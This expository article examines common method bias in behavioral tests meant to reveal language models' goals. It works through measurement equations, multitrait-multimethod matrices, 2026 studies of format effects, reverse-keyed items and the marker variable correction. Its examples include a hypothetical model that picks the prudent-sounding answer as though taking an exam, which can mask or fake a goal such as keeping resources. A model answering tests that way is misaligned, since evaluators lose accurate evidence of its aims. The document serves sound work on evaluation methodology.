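# Marker variables and procedural remedies for common method bias in tests of language models' goals

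## Why tests that agree may share an error

Common method bias is an error in the estimated relation between two tests that arises because both gather their scores in the same way. Psychologists have studied it since 1959, mainly in surveys, where one person often answers every question on one form in one sitting. The same error can arise when researchers test language models to find out what the models are trying to achieve. A goal test is a behavioral test whose score researchers interpret as evidence of a model's aims or preferences, and a test battery is a set of goal tests whose results they interpret together.

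Suppose two tests measure whether a model seeks to keep resources. In the first, the model manages a company's rented computers and repeatedly chooses between (A) keeping spare capacity and (B) returning it. In the second, it runs a research fund and repeatedly chooses between (A) keeping money left over at the end of the year and (B) returning it. A model that picks the keeping option 80% of the time on both tests may be seeking to keep resources. It could also get those scores by favoring whichever option is labeled A, or by treating every multiple-choice question as an exam and picking the answer that sounds prudent. How much the second test adds to the evidence from the first therefore depends on what the two tests share besides the goal.

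A test's method is everything about it, including the answer format, wording, setting and scorer, except what its designers want to measure. Survey researchers define the term at least as broadly. *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*, a 2003 review by Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, includes everything from the content of single items to the general context, along with habits of response such as agreeing with any statement. Trait variance is the part of the differences in scores that comes from what the test is meant to measure, here the goal. A method factor is an influence of the method that affects every test using it, such as a tendency to choose option A. Common method variance is the part of the differences in scores that several tests share because they use the same method, and common method bias is the error this variance causes in the estimated relation between two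 tests.

### The measurement equation

A little algebra shows how far a method factor can push two tests toward agreement. Charles Lance, in the panel discussion by Brannick, Chan and colleagues (2010), *What is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It?*, treats a score as the sum of three parts. In slightly different letters:

X = tG + mM + e

Here X is a model's score on the test, G is the strength of its goal, M is its standing on the method factor (for example, how strongly it leans toward option A) and e is random error. The trait loading t is the weight of the goal in the score, and the method loading m is that of the method factor. For simplicity, assume that X, G and M each have a mean of zero and a variance of one across the models in the study, and that G, M and e are uncorrelated. Then t² of the score's variance comes from the goal, m² from the method factor and the rest from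 random error.

Now take two tests that share a method and have different goals, G₁ and G₂, which correlate at g. Multiply the two score equations together and average over the model panel, the set of models that take the same tests. Every product of uncorrelated terms averages to zero, and what remains is the correlation between the tests:

r = t₁t₂g + m₁m₂

If two tests measure unrelated goals and each has a method loading of 0.5, then g is zero and so is the first term, but the tests still correlate at r = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

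When the goals are related, the observed correlation between the tests can be higher or lower than the correlation between the goals, g. If both tests have trait loadings of 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.49g + 0.25. This overstates g when g is below about 0.49 and understates it when g is above that. Even two tests of the same goal would correlate at only 0.74. Lance describes a study of life satisfaction ratings in which measurement error lowered the correlations about as much as the shared method raised them. The observed same-method correlations averaged 0.30, and the estimated correlations between the underlying traits averaged 0.29. He thinks this may have been a coincidence, and nobody knows how common it is.

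A method factor can also lower a correlation outright. Suppose the designers put the keeping option first in one test and second in the other. A lean toward A then raises the first score and lowers the second, so m₂ becomes −0.5 and the method term −0.25. Two tests of the very same goal would now correlate at only 0.24. For tests whose methods differ, the equation needs one more quantity, the correlation h between the two method factors:

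r = t₁t₂g + m₁m₂h

When the tests share a single method, h = 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier form. When their methods are unrelated, h = 0 and the method term drops out, but each method still adds variance, which weakens the correlation. James Conway, another panelist, gives the example of correlating employees' ratings of a supervisor with an objective index of financial success. The two measures are unlikely to share a method factor, and the irrelevant variance in each makes the relation look weaker than it is.

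A single correlation therefore cannot show whether two tests agree because they measure the same goal or because they share a method. Two tests would correlate at 0.49 if they measured one goal by unrelated methods (g = 1, h = 0), or if they measured different, partly related goals by the same method (g = 0.49, h = 1).

### Crossing goals with methods

Researchers can check for shared error by measuring more than one trait by more than one method and comparing all the correlations in one table. Campbell and Fiske (1959) named this table in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They regarded every test as a "trait-method unit", a combination of some content with a procedure that could also be used for other content.

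In an example with language models, two goals, keeping resources and winning the user's approval, are each measured by two methods, multiple choice and an agent task. In the agent task, the model works with software tools in a simulated office, and a program scores its log of actions. The numbers below come from the equation, with invented inputs: trait loadings of 0.7, method loadings of 0.5, a correlation of 0.2 between the goals and none between the methods.

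| | Resources, multiple choice | Approval, multiple choice | Resources, agent task | Approval, agent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, multiple choice | (0.74) | | | |
| Approval, multiple choice | 0.35 | (0.74) | | |
| Resources, agent task | 0.49 | 0.10 | (0.74) | |
| Approval, agent task | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.35 | (0.74) |

Tests of different goals correlate at 0.35 when they share a method and at 0.10 when they use different methods. The goals are equally related in both cases, so the gap of 0.25 has to come from the method factor, and it equals the product of the two method loadings. Campbell and Fiske read their own made-up matrix in the same way, where the corresponding values were 0.51 and 0.22. The comparison assumes that all the tests are about equally reliable. Evidence for the goal itself comes from the correlation of 0.49 between tests of the same goal that use different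 methods.

The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, each test's correlation with a repeat of itself. A battery can have high reliability even if it mostly measures its own format. The reliabilities here would be just as high if the loadings were swapped, to 0.5 for the goal and 0.7 for the method, but the same goal would then correlate at only 0.25 across methods, and different goals under a shared method would correlate at 0.54.

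Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for a good matrix. Correlations for the same trait across methods should be large enough to take seriously. They should exceed the correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method, and also those between different traits measured by one method. Finally, the traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods measure them. This last check needs at least three traits, because two have only one relation between them. Many measures in the published matrices they reviewed failed, often because different traits measured by one method correlated more strongly than the same trait measured by different methods.

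One of their cases comes close to the two resource tests. A study of attitudes toward authority used both an interview and a check-list of descriptive traits. The two measures of attitude toward one's boss correlated at −0.10, so the check-list had not measured what the interview had. The two measures of attitude toward one's father correlated at 0.40. Yet within the interview, attitude toward the father and attitude toward the boss correlated at 0.64, which on its own looks like evidence of a general attitude toward authority.

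Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the matrix's weaknesses in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. Raw correlations reflect measurement error as well as the relation of interest, and the 1959 rules include no significance tests. The fullest statistical model, which estimates correlated trait factors and correlated method factors together, often yields no usable solution, even on data simulated to suit it. Marsh and colleagues keep the matrix but fill it with correlations corrected for measurement error.

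They also stress, as Campbell and Fiske had conceded, that the line between trait and method depends on the tester's purpose. One researcher may treat a habit of agreeing with statements as a source of error, while another sets out to measure it. This difficulty comes up quickly with language models. If a model gives back the spare computers because it gives whatever answer people are likely to approve of, a researcher testing for resource-keeping will count that tendency as method, while a researcher studying approval-seeking will count it as the goal.

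### How serious the problem is in surveys

Researchers have estimated how much each part of the equation contributes to a typical score for people. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) averages the results of seven meta-analytic studies of multitrait-multimethod matrices. About 41% of the variance came from the trait, 24% from the method and 33% from random error. The average is rough because it gives equal weight to an analysis of 70 matrices and to a single data set on 164 manufacturing plants. One of the seven studies also reports medians, which is partly why the shares add up to less than 100%. The method share ranged from 18% to 32%. If two measures shared one method factor that accounted for 24% of the variance in each, they would correlate at 0.24 even if the traits were unrelated, which is nearly the correlation in the worked example above.

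Attitude measures, perhaps the nearest thing in this literature to a goal test, fare worse. In the analysis of 70 matrices, method accounted for 40.7% of their variance and trait for only 29.8%, and the methods correlated with one another at about 0.56. Podsakoff and colleagues put these figures into the fuller form of the equation in their 2003 review and found that two unrelated attitudes would have an observed correlation of 0.23, and two perfectly correlated ones only 0.52.

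Some researchers think the worry is overblown. Spector (2006), in *Method Variance in Organizational Research: Truth or Urban Legend?*, doubts that a method by itself inflates correlations to any significant degree. He would drop the term "common method variance" and refer to particular biases, each arising from the combination of a construct and the method used to measure it. In *Method Variance as an Artifact in Self-Reported Affect and Perceptions at Work* (1987), he had found little sign of such bias in well-developed scales, though he warned against taking their validity for granted. In the panel discussion, he argues that questionnaire studies find many correlations near zero, which should not happen if using a questionnaire inflated every correlation.

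Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, argue that common method bias is rare in published work. They use "bias" more narrowly, only for method variance large enough to lead to a wrong conclusion. A shared method raises correlations, but unreliable measurement lowers them. In a simulation they cite, by Fuller and colleagues, scales of typical reliability gave inflated correlations only when the method accounted for more than 60% of total variance. Bozionelos and Simmering also reviewed 1,710 studies in human resource management and found that after-the-fact checks in those studies seldom indicated bias. As for the early warnings, they point out that of three analyses of the same data sets, published between 1987 and 1990, one found no real danger, one found a clear danger, and one found something in between.

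Podsakoff and colleagues replied in 2024 that this verdict rests on poor checks. The most popular one, Harman's single-factor test, indicates a problem only if one factor accounts for more than half of the variance in all the items, so a method factor well below that threshold can distort correlations undetected. Another common check adds an unmeasured method factor to the statistical model. In one simulation, it correctly identified whether method variance was present only about 41% of the time. Even many negative results from checks like these are therefore weak evidence that the data are free of method bias.

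The argument from offsetting errors also fails when two traits are unrelated. Measurement error offsets inflation by shrinking a true relation, so there is no offset when no true relation exists. In the equation, if g = 0, then r = m₁m₂ whatever the trait loadings are. This case matters for goal tests because a researcher may be trying to find out whether two tests track one goal or two unrelated ones. Spector's near-zero correlations do not settle the dispute either, because a negative relation between traits can cancel out a positive one between methods, as Campbell and Fiske had noted.

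His point about particular biases is stronger. The equation adds the method's influence to the goal's, with no term for a format that distorts answers about money but not answers about approval. If biases are that specific, a single estimate of the method's effect across a battery will be wrong for some of its tests.

None of the human percentages carries over to language models, because they describe differences among people. Researchers have to test models to measure how much answer format affects a model's responses.

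### The tests and the model

The equation describes differences across a panel of models, so the researcher who began with one model and two scores of 80% has no correlation to work with. Whether the tests measure one thing across models is easy to confuse with whether this particular model seeks to keep resources, but the two questions need different data.

Correlations across a panel of models are evidence about the tests, and they can show no problem even when every model's score is wrong. Suppose the multiple-choice format raises every model's rate of keeping answers by 20 points. Adding a constant to every score changes no correlation, so the matrix would show no method factor, even though each model would look 20 points more acquisitive than it is. Conversely, some models in a panel may lean toward A and others toward B, which produces a strong method factor, while the model under study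 leans neither way and its scores are about right.

To learn about one model, researchers have to test it repeatedly with the same content and different methods. David Chan explains in Brannick and colleagues that any difference in scores comes from the method when only the method changes, and that the method cannot explain a difference when only the content changes. He and a colleague once gave the same test of workplace judgment on paper and on video. The gap between racial groups depended on the medium, but not after they controlled for reading comprehension, which they had measured separately. They had therefore found a method effect and identified reading comprehension as a likely cause.

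The equivalent test for a language model would pose the decision about the spare computers in four ways: with keeping them as option A, with keeping them as option B, as an open question, and as an agent task. If the model keeps the computers 80% of the time in the first version and 30% in the second, position accounts for much of the original score. Repeating the question in identical words would not reveal this effect. Campbell and Fiske count agreement between maximally similar methods as reliability, and only agreement between maximally different methods as validity.

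Testing one model repeatedly is roughly like surveying the same people many times. In such surveys, researchers usually subtract each person's own average, which, as the 2024 review explains, removes stable differences between people, including their response habits. It does not remove the effects of passing moods or of the items themselves. Repeated tests of one model have a similar limit, because an influence common to every version of the test will not show up as a difference between versions.

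### Before or after the data

Researchers can deal with a shared method at two points. A procedural remedy changes how they collect the data, so that the tests do not share a method factor in the first place. A statistical correction is a calculation that removes an estimate of common method variance once the data are in. Both are aimed at the same term, as the equation shows when it is solved for the relation between the goals:

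g = (r − m₁m₂h) / t₁t₂

A procedural remedy tries to make m₁m₂h small by weakening the method effects or by using methods that are largely unrelated. A statistical correction instead estimates the term after the data are collected and subtracts it. In surveys, the estimate often comes from a marker variable, a measure whose content isn't expected to relate to that of the other measures. Its correlation with them is attributed to the shared method.

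Podsakoff and colleagues sort the procedural remedies into four kinds: taking the measures from different sources, separating them in time or with other material, protecting respondents' anonymity so that they feel less judged, and reducing what the answer scales have in common. They advise starting with these and using statistical techniques only for a specific source of bias that researchers can identify and measure.

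Language models add a practical reason to use procedural remedies before statistical corrections. The corrections rely on correlations across respondents, so they need a panel of models. The panel must include at least about 60 models for a correlation of 0.25 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A researcher with one model to assess can use only the procedural remedies.

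## Evidence that test format drives agreement between language model tests

Two studies from 2026 each gave a set of tests to more than 50 language models, enough to estimate how much of the agreement between tests comes from their format. One used existing benchmarks of ability and safety, and the other used personality questionnaires and risk-taking tasks that psychologists wrote for people. Both found that format had a large effect. These results show how strong a method factor can be in language models, but neither study used a battery of goal tests, where the factor may be stronger or weaker.

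### Benchmarks that share a format

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks measure abilities such as reasoning, and 39 measure safety-related behavior such as refusing dangerous requests. They labeled each benchmark with the concept its designers claimed to measure, ranked the models on each one and correlated the rankings.

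The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. Four barely separated the best models from the median one. The other four ranked models partly by how well they followed the required answer format, which is a method factor. One of these required single-word replies, although 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 models scored zero on all 52. The remaining 48 benchmarks are therefore free of the crudest format effects.

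Nobody had designed these benchmarks to measure every concept by every method, so Desai and colleagues could not fill in a complete multitrait-multimethod matrix. They used a partial Mantel test instead, a regression in which each pair of benchmarks is one data point. In outline, it is

r = a + c × (same concept) + f × (same format) + error

Here r is the correlation between the two rankings, and each term in parentheses is 1 if the pair shares that feature and 0 if not. The coefficient f is positive if pairs with the same format tend to correlate more strongly than other pairs, after controlling for shared concepts. Each benchmark belongs to many pairs, so the data points are not independent and an ordinary significance test would overstate the significance of f. A Mantel test shuffles the benchmarks many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a coefficient as large as the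 real one.

The regression covered about 20 benchmarks of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal. Some were multiple-choice. Others asked for free responses, which were scored either by exact match with a reference answer or by an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Desai and colleagues grouped these formats in two ways.

| Formats compared | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared concept |
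|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, exact match and LLM judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| LLM judge and everything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

With three test formats, the coefficients for shared format and shared concept are both clearly above zero, and the coefficient for format is twice as large. Shared concept does not predict agreement between tests when there are only two formats.

The second row is weaker evidence, although it looks more dramatic. Every judge-scored benchmark in this group measures refusal, and only one refusal benchmark, the multiple-choice part of a suite called SG-Bench, is scored without a judge. That one benchmark therefore provides almost all the evidence on whether the refusal benchmarks agree because of their topic or their format. Its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of other refusal tests, and they correlated at about 0.5 with two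 reasoning benchmarks, one of them based on a law school admission test. But this may be because picking the safer of two answers is a different skill from declining to write a dangerous one.

In a second analysis, Desai and colleagues tried to predict models' answers to individual questions, first from a single score for both benchmarks in a pair and then from a separate score for each. For SG-Bench and the same two reasoning benchmarks, separate scores improved the predictions by well over what is usual when a safety benchmark is paired with an ability benchmark. So although the benchmarks ranked the models similarly, the models' answers on them followed different patterns.

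General ability is a larger problem, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not remove it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size predicts benchmark scores so strongly that factors extracted from those scores often end up measuring size. In the two-format comparison, nearly all the benchmarks without a judge test reasoning or comprehension, and a strong model does well on both. Pairs of these benchmarks share a format and correlate highly, so the regression attributes to format some of the correlation that ability produced. Ability also lowers the concept coefficient, because ability benchmarks correlated about as strongly across concepts as within them. The coefficient of −0.058 is therefore weak evidence that a test's concept makes no difference.

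Desai and colleagues ran two checks on the gap between the format and concept coefficients, which is 0.58 in the two-format version. The gap was 0.43 among models released before October 2024 and 0.84 among later ones, so older and weaker models do not explain it. It stayed at 0.58 when they changed the judge on four benchmarks, so the quirks of one judge are an unlikely cause. However, refusal and judge scoring coincide in both checks, so neither check can separate their effects.

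### Bias benchmarks

The benchmarks of social bias allow a more direct comparison, because several of them produce one score for gender and another for race. If they measured those two biases, gender scores from different benchmarks should agree better than the gender and race scores from a single benchmark. Desai and colleagues instead found that the correlation between scores from the same benchmark was, on average, 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same bias from different benchmarks.

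The 0.72 may not all be method variance. A model might be prejudiced in general, which would make its gender and race scores agree. The benchmarks also define bias differently. One measures whether predictions about people's incomes differ between groups. Another, BBQ, describes a situation and asks a question that the description often leaves open, such as whether the man or the woman is strong when the two go to the gym together. A model that names the man may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have failed to notice that the passage doesn't say. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. General ability behaves like a method factor here, since it affects the gender and race scores alike and has little to do with what the test is meant to measure.

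A battery of goal tests could have the same problem. If one team uses a single template to write ten scenarios about keeping resources, the scores will probably agree, much as the gender and race scores do within BBQ. Agreement with another team's tests of the same goal would be better evidence that the scenarios measure that goal, but safety benchmarks often lack such agreement. The average correlation between benchmarks of the same concept was 0.29 lower for safety concepts than for abilities, and the correlations for refusal and bias were often close to zero or negative. The format regression did not include the collection's closest equivalent to a goal test, a set of two-option questions about advanced AI risks.

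### Reversing the items

Desai and colleagues also report a result that suggests how to separate a shared tendency from what a test is meant to measure. Some of their benchmarks contain both dangerous requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless requests that look dangerous, which it should answer. Good performance on the two kinds of request correlated at −0.42, so models that refused more of the dangerous requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. With dangerous requests alone, researchers could not distinguish a model that recognizes danger from one that refuses too readily.

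Psychologists use reverse-keyed items for the same purpose. Agreeing with such an item indicates a low level of the trait. In a test of neuroticism, "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed and "I worry about things" is forward-keyed. A neurotic person will agree that they worry and disagree that they keep their cool, while someone who agrees with everything will agree with both.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) applied this idea to 56 models, 46 open and ten proprietary. They used 29 instruments, their term for a scale or task that measures a single trait. Five came from a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also taken, and 24 came from a set of questionnaires and tasks on risk-taking with 1,507 human participants. In the tasks, the equivalent of a reverse-keyed item is a choice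 with the risky and safe options swapped.

Their model of an answer, in slightly different letters, is

x = s + k(T − s) + b + e

Here s is the midpoint of the answer scale, T is the respondent's trait, b is its response bias and e is random error. The sign k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias is a lean toward one end of the scale, or toward one option label, whatever the item is about. Averaged over many items, the random error disappears, and the mean answers to forward items (F) and reverse items (R) are

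F = T + b

R = 2s − T + b

Subtracting R from F cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait. Half the difference and half the sum therefore give the two estimates:

T = s + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − s

The earlier example of the spare computers shows how this works for a two-option test, and the calculation needs data from only one model. The model kept the computers 80% of the time when keeping them was option A and 30% of the time when it was option B, so it chose A in 80% of the first set of trials and 70% of the second. If each choice of A counts as 1 and each choice of B as 0, the midpoint is 0.5. The trait estimate is then 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.7)/2 = 0.55, and the bias is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 − 0.5 = 0.25. The model therefore had a weak preference for keeping the computers and a lean of 25 percentage points toward A, which together looked like a strong preference in the first set of trials.

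A panel is necessary for the next step, which is to find out whether models differ mainly in their traits or in their biases. The trait raises F and lowers R, while the bias raises both. If the two are independent across respondents, the covariance of F and R is the variance of b minus the variance of T. Divide this by the sum of the two variances and the result is the correlation between F and R, written ρ. Rearranged, this gives the share of the systematic differences that comes from bias:

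bias share = Var(b) / (Var(T) + Var(b)) = (1 + ρ)/2

Among people, the correlation ρ was negative for all five personality traits, ranging from −0.69 to −0.82, and bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variance. Among the models, ρ was positive for all five, from 0.61 to 0.81, and bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance. Without the five models that gave the same number in answer to every item, ρ was still between 0.55 and 0.74, so bias would account for roughly 78% to 87%.

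These shares leave out random error, and they can be high either because bias is large or because the trait hardly varies. Both seem to have happened here, since the models bunched near the middle of every trait scale and many had more bias than a typical person. Measured by bias alone, the proprietary models did much better, matching the median person on two of the five traits and having about twice as much bias on two others. If models differ more in their goals than in their extraversion, the same amount of bias would be a smaller share of the total.

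Response bias is also only one kind of method effect. By the averages from the multitrait-multimethod studies of people, method makes up about 37% of the combined trait and method variance, compared with the 9% to 16% that Meyer and colleagues attributed to bias among people. Their estimator counts an effect as bias only if it doesn't depend on the item's content. Giving whichever answer sounds better does depend on content, so, as they point out, their estimator counts it as part of the trait. A model that treats the question about spare computers as an exam and always gives the prudent-sounding answer would get a bias score of zero and a misleading goal score.

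### Agreement among unbalanced items

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by showing that its items correlate with one another. The same model of answers shows why this defense can fail. Before computing the correlations, researchers flip the answers to reverse-keyed items so that a high number always means a high level of the trait. A forward item then carries T + b and a reverse item carries T − b. Two items with the same keying have a covariance of Var(T) + Var(b), and two with opposite keying have a covariance of Var(T) − Var(b). In a long questionnaire where a proportion p of the items are reverse-keyed, about 2p(1 − p) of the pairs have opposite keying, so the average covariance is

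Var(T) + (1 − 2p)² Var(b)

All of the bias counts as consistency if no items are reverse-keyed, but the bias cancels if half are, and then only the trait can make the scored answers consistent across items.

Meyer and colleagues found that the average correlation between items in language models' answers fell as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95 across the 29 instruments. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of a questionnaire's reliability, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally count as good or excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero. Among people, the relation between reverse-keying and consistency was much weaker, at −0.41, and balanced instruments kept much of their consistency.

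The behavioral tasks were no less biased than the questionnaires. Where an instrument had items of both kinds, bias was larger for risk-taking than for personality. Meyer and colleagues think this may be because training data contain more about personality tests. In these data, replacing questions with choices did not help unless the options also swapped positions, so a goal test that has a model choose between gambles may not avoid the weaknesses of asking it about itself.

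The relation held across ten ways of prompting the models and obtaining their answers, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. It was about as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. Some of these variants reversed the answer scale for every item, which moves the bias to the other end but doesn't balance the instrument, because every item is still affected in the same direction. Reversing the scale for only half the items might separate bias from trait without rewriting any items, but Meyer and colleagues have not tested this.

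### What kind of bias it is

A tendency to agree with users doesn't explain the data well, even though developers train models to be helpful and models are known to flatter. It should push models the same way, whereas some leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end. Random answering doesn't fit either, because each model's bias was fairly stable in size and direction. Meyer and colleagues leave the cause open.

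They found that a model's bias was most stable within one questionnaire or type of instrument and less stable between questionnaires and tasks. In the measurement equation, h, the correlation between two method factors, is therefore higher for tests of the same type. Combining a questionnaire with a task should reduce the error they share, though it may not remove it. The finding also partly supports Spector's view that method biases are specific.

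How far these findings apply to goal tests is uncertain. The instruments were written for people, and an item such as "I like to go to parties" may mean little for a model that has never been to one. Models could then default to the number they usually pick because the item gives them no reason to choose. A model can at least make a decision about rented computers, so its answers there may depend more on content. But the lottery tasks also present a definite choice, and they showed the same problem.

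The panel also has gaps. Its open models ranged from one billion to 70 billion parameters, and bias fell only slightly with size across that range, with no statistically significant relation for any trait. The researchers accessed the ten proprietary models in April and May 2026. These had less bias than the open models, but there are too few of them to estimate separately how much they differ from one another. Someone assessing a frontier model should expect less bias than the panel average but should still measure it.

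### A shared dimension across questionnaires

In a third study, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) found even broader agreement between tests but explained it differently. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in scores, although the questionnaires covered subjects as different as anxiety, empathy and political attitudes. The next largest accounted for 12.0%.

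This supports the suspicion that tests with different names can measure much the same thing in language models, but it is weaker evidence about what that thing is. Plisiecki and colleagues built each questionnaire's score from the main pattern in the models' own answers, without using the scoring key for people. If that pattern is a tendency to choose high numbers, the score will reflect that tendency.

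They think the dimension mostly reflects content, particularly how readily a model claims to have feelings and bodily sensations. To check this, they had three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rate items on six properties. Among 289 rated items, those about inner life tended to correlate more positively with the dimension, and those that would make a respondent look good tended to correlate more negatively. All six ratings together explained only 22.1% of the differences between items, so other influences, including format, could explain much of the rest.

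The item about feeling overwhelmed when upset correlated with the dimension at 0.82, and the one about usually remaining calm correlated at −0.65. If the models had only been favoring high numbers, both correlations would have had the same sign, so the items' content must matter. But seven of the ten most negative correlations came from one questionnaire, including those for items about being hurt by criticism and worrying about having done poorly, which are plainly about inner life. Something about that questionnaire, perhaps the direction of its answer scale, seems to matter too.

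The two explanations may overlap. A model that avoids claiming any inner life could reject both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", since each seems to presuppose feelings. Meyer and colleagues' method would record this as a lean toward low numbers, even though the model was responding to the items' content. This reluctance can't fully explain the results, because it would not make a model favor one label in a choice between lotteries. Splitting the 45 questionnaires by keying would show how much of the shared dimension consists of answers that move together regardless of the item's direction.

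The same reluctance could affect goal tests written in the first person. A model that avoids describing itself as wanting anything might reject both "I want to keep spare capacity" and "I want to give spare capacity back". Balanced items would keep this reluctance out of the goal score, because the two rejections cancel. They would not remove the effect of a tendency to give answers that look good, which would lead the model to reject the first statement and accept the second, just as a real preference for giving the capacity back would.

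## The marker variable correction and its assumptions

Reverse-keyed items cancel a response bias only if the researchers wrote enough of them. The marker variable correction leaves the tests as they are and adds a marker, which is a measure that should be unrelated to what the tests measure. In a questionnaire about leadership and job satisfaction, the marker could be questions about how much people like the color blue. If those answers correlate with people's opinions of their boss, the size of the correlation indicates how much people's general habits of answering add to the correlation between leadership and job satisfaction.

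Michael Lindell and David Whitney turned this idea into a formula in 2001. A technique from the 1980s was meant to remove method variance by taking out whatever all the items had most in common. According to *A Critique of the Marker Variable Technique* (Sharma, Yetton and Crawford, 2010), Lindell and Whitney objected that this also removes real relations and leaves "virtually meaningless results". For example, if every test in a battery concerns keeping resources, the goal may well be what the tests have most in common.

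### Deriving the adjusted correlation

The formula starts from partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two scores after removing what a third variable accounts for in each. For two tests X and Y and a method factor M, it is

partial r = (r − r_XM × r_YM) / √((1 − r_XM²)(1 − r_YM²))

Here r is the observed correlation between the tests, and r_XM and r_YM are their correlations with the method factor. In the measurement equation, a test's correlation with the method factor is simply its method loading. If both tests have the same method loading m, the formula becomes

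partial r = (r − m²) / (1 − m²)

Researchers cannot observe m, but the marker supplies an estimate. If the marker also has a method loading of m, and its content is unrelated to that of the tests, it correlates with each of them at m × m = m². Lindell and Whitney therefore put the marker's correlation, rM, in place of m²:

adjusted r = (r − rM) / (1 − rM)

The numerator subtracts the method's contribution from the correlation. The denominator adjusts for the reduction in each test's variance when the method factor is removed.

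Suppose two tests correlate at 0.45 and the marker correlates with them at 0.25. The adjusted correlation is (0.45 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.27. To find out whether it is significantly different from zero, researchers compute

t = adjusted r × √(n − 3) / √(1 − adjusted r²)

where n is the number of respondents. The usual formula for an unadjusted correlation has n − 2 in place of n − 3. With 50 respondents, t falls from 3.49 before the adjustment to 1.90 after it, and the threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 2.01. A relation that looked well established no longer passes the test.

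Treating the marker as an ordinary control variable corrects for much less. If researchers put the marker into the partial correlation formula in place of M, they subtract only 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.06, and the correlation falls from 0.45 to 0.41. The marker is a poor measure of the method factor because most of its variance comes from its own content and from random error, so controlling for it removes only a little of the method's effect. A later version of the technique, which adds the marker to a regression as another predictor, has the same weakness. Lindell and Whitney avoid it by assuming that the marker's method loading equals that of the tests.

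### Choosing the marker correlation

A marker usually correlates a little differently with each of the other measures, so researchers must choose which correlation to use as rM. Lindell and Whitney recommend the smallest. They also allow researchers who did not include a marker to use the smallest positive correlation between any two measures in the study. They reason that if the method adds the same amount to every correlation, and no true relation is negative, then no correlation can be lower than the method's contribution, and the smallest should be closest to it.

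This reasoning holds for true correlations, but researchers only have estimates from a sample. Suppose ten pairs of unrelated measures all have a true correlation of 0.25 because of a shared method. In a sample of 50 people, the estimates will vary, and the smallest of the ten will average only about 0.04. The correction would then reduce a correlation of 0.45 to 0.43 instead of 0.27. Lindell and Whitney recognized that picking the smallest value after the fact allows "capitalizing on chance", and suggested using the second-smallest as a safeguard. In this example, the second-smallest would average about 0.11, still less than half the true value.

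The rule can also overcorrect. If all the measures in a study are truly related, even the smallest correlation contains some trait variance, and the correction removes it. This is a serious problem for a battery of goal tests. If every test measures resource-keeping equally well, all the correlations between them are about the same, and subtracting the smallest leaves almost nothing, even if the model really has the goal.

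Sharma and colleagues examined how much the choice matters in practice. They collected published studies of the relation between how useful people find a technology and how much they use it, and applied six selection rules to the correlations in each study. The table shows the averages, which also appear in *Controlling for Method Bias* (Yetton, Sharma and Crawford, 2011).

| Correlation used as rM | Average rM | Average adjusted correlation | Significant results lost |
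|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in the study | 0.11 | 0.29 | 24.6% |
| Second-smallest in the study | 0.16 | 0.24 | 39.3% |
| Smallest involving usefulness | 0.18 | 0.22 | 45.9% |
| Smallest involving use | 0.16 | 0.25 | 31.2% |
| Second-smallest involving usefulness | 0.28 | 0.09 | 60.7% |
| Second-smallest involving use | 0.24 | 0.16 | 55.7% |

The average correlation before adjustment was 0.37 or 0.38, depending on how many studies reported the necessary data. The first and fifth rules are both published recommendations, so a researcher could choose the first to keep a result, and a critic could choose the fifth to eliminate it. The table doesn't show which rule is right. The higher values of rM may be better estimates of the method effect, or they may include real relations, since studies of technology use tend to measure related variables.

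To account for uncertainty in rM, Lindell and Whitney propose a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers repeat the correction with larger values of rM, such as the third-smallest correlation or the upper end of a confidence interval. In the example with 50 respondents, the 75th percentile for a marker correlation of 0.25 is about 0.34, which gives an adjusted correlation of 0.17. The 95th percentile is about 0.46, which removes the correlation completely. With a sample this small, the analysis shows how large the uncertainty is but does little to establish whether any correlation remains after the correction.

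Researchers can avoid most of the arbitrariness by choosing both the marker and the rule before they collect data, which prevents them from picking the estimate that suits them. The correction will still be uncertain, and its accuracy depends on four assumptions about the marker and the method factor.

### Is the marker's content really unrelated?

Lindell and Whitney defined a marker as a scale that is theoretically unrelated to at least one other scale in the questionnaire. If the theory is wrong, rM contains a real relation as well as a method effect. Suppose the marker's content adds 0.10 to its correlation with the tests in the worked example. Then rM rises from 0.25 to 0.35, and the adjusted correlation falls from 0.27 to 0.15. The researcher would mistake part of a true relation for method bias.

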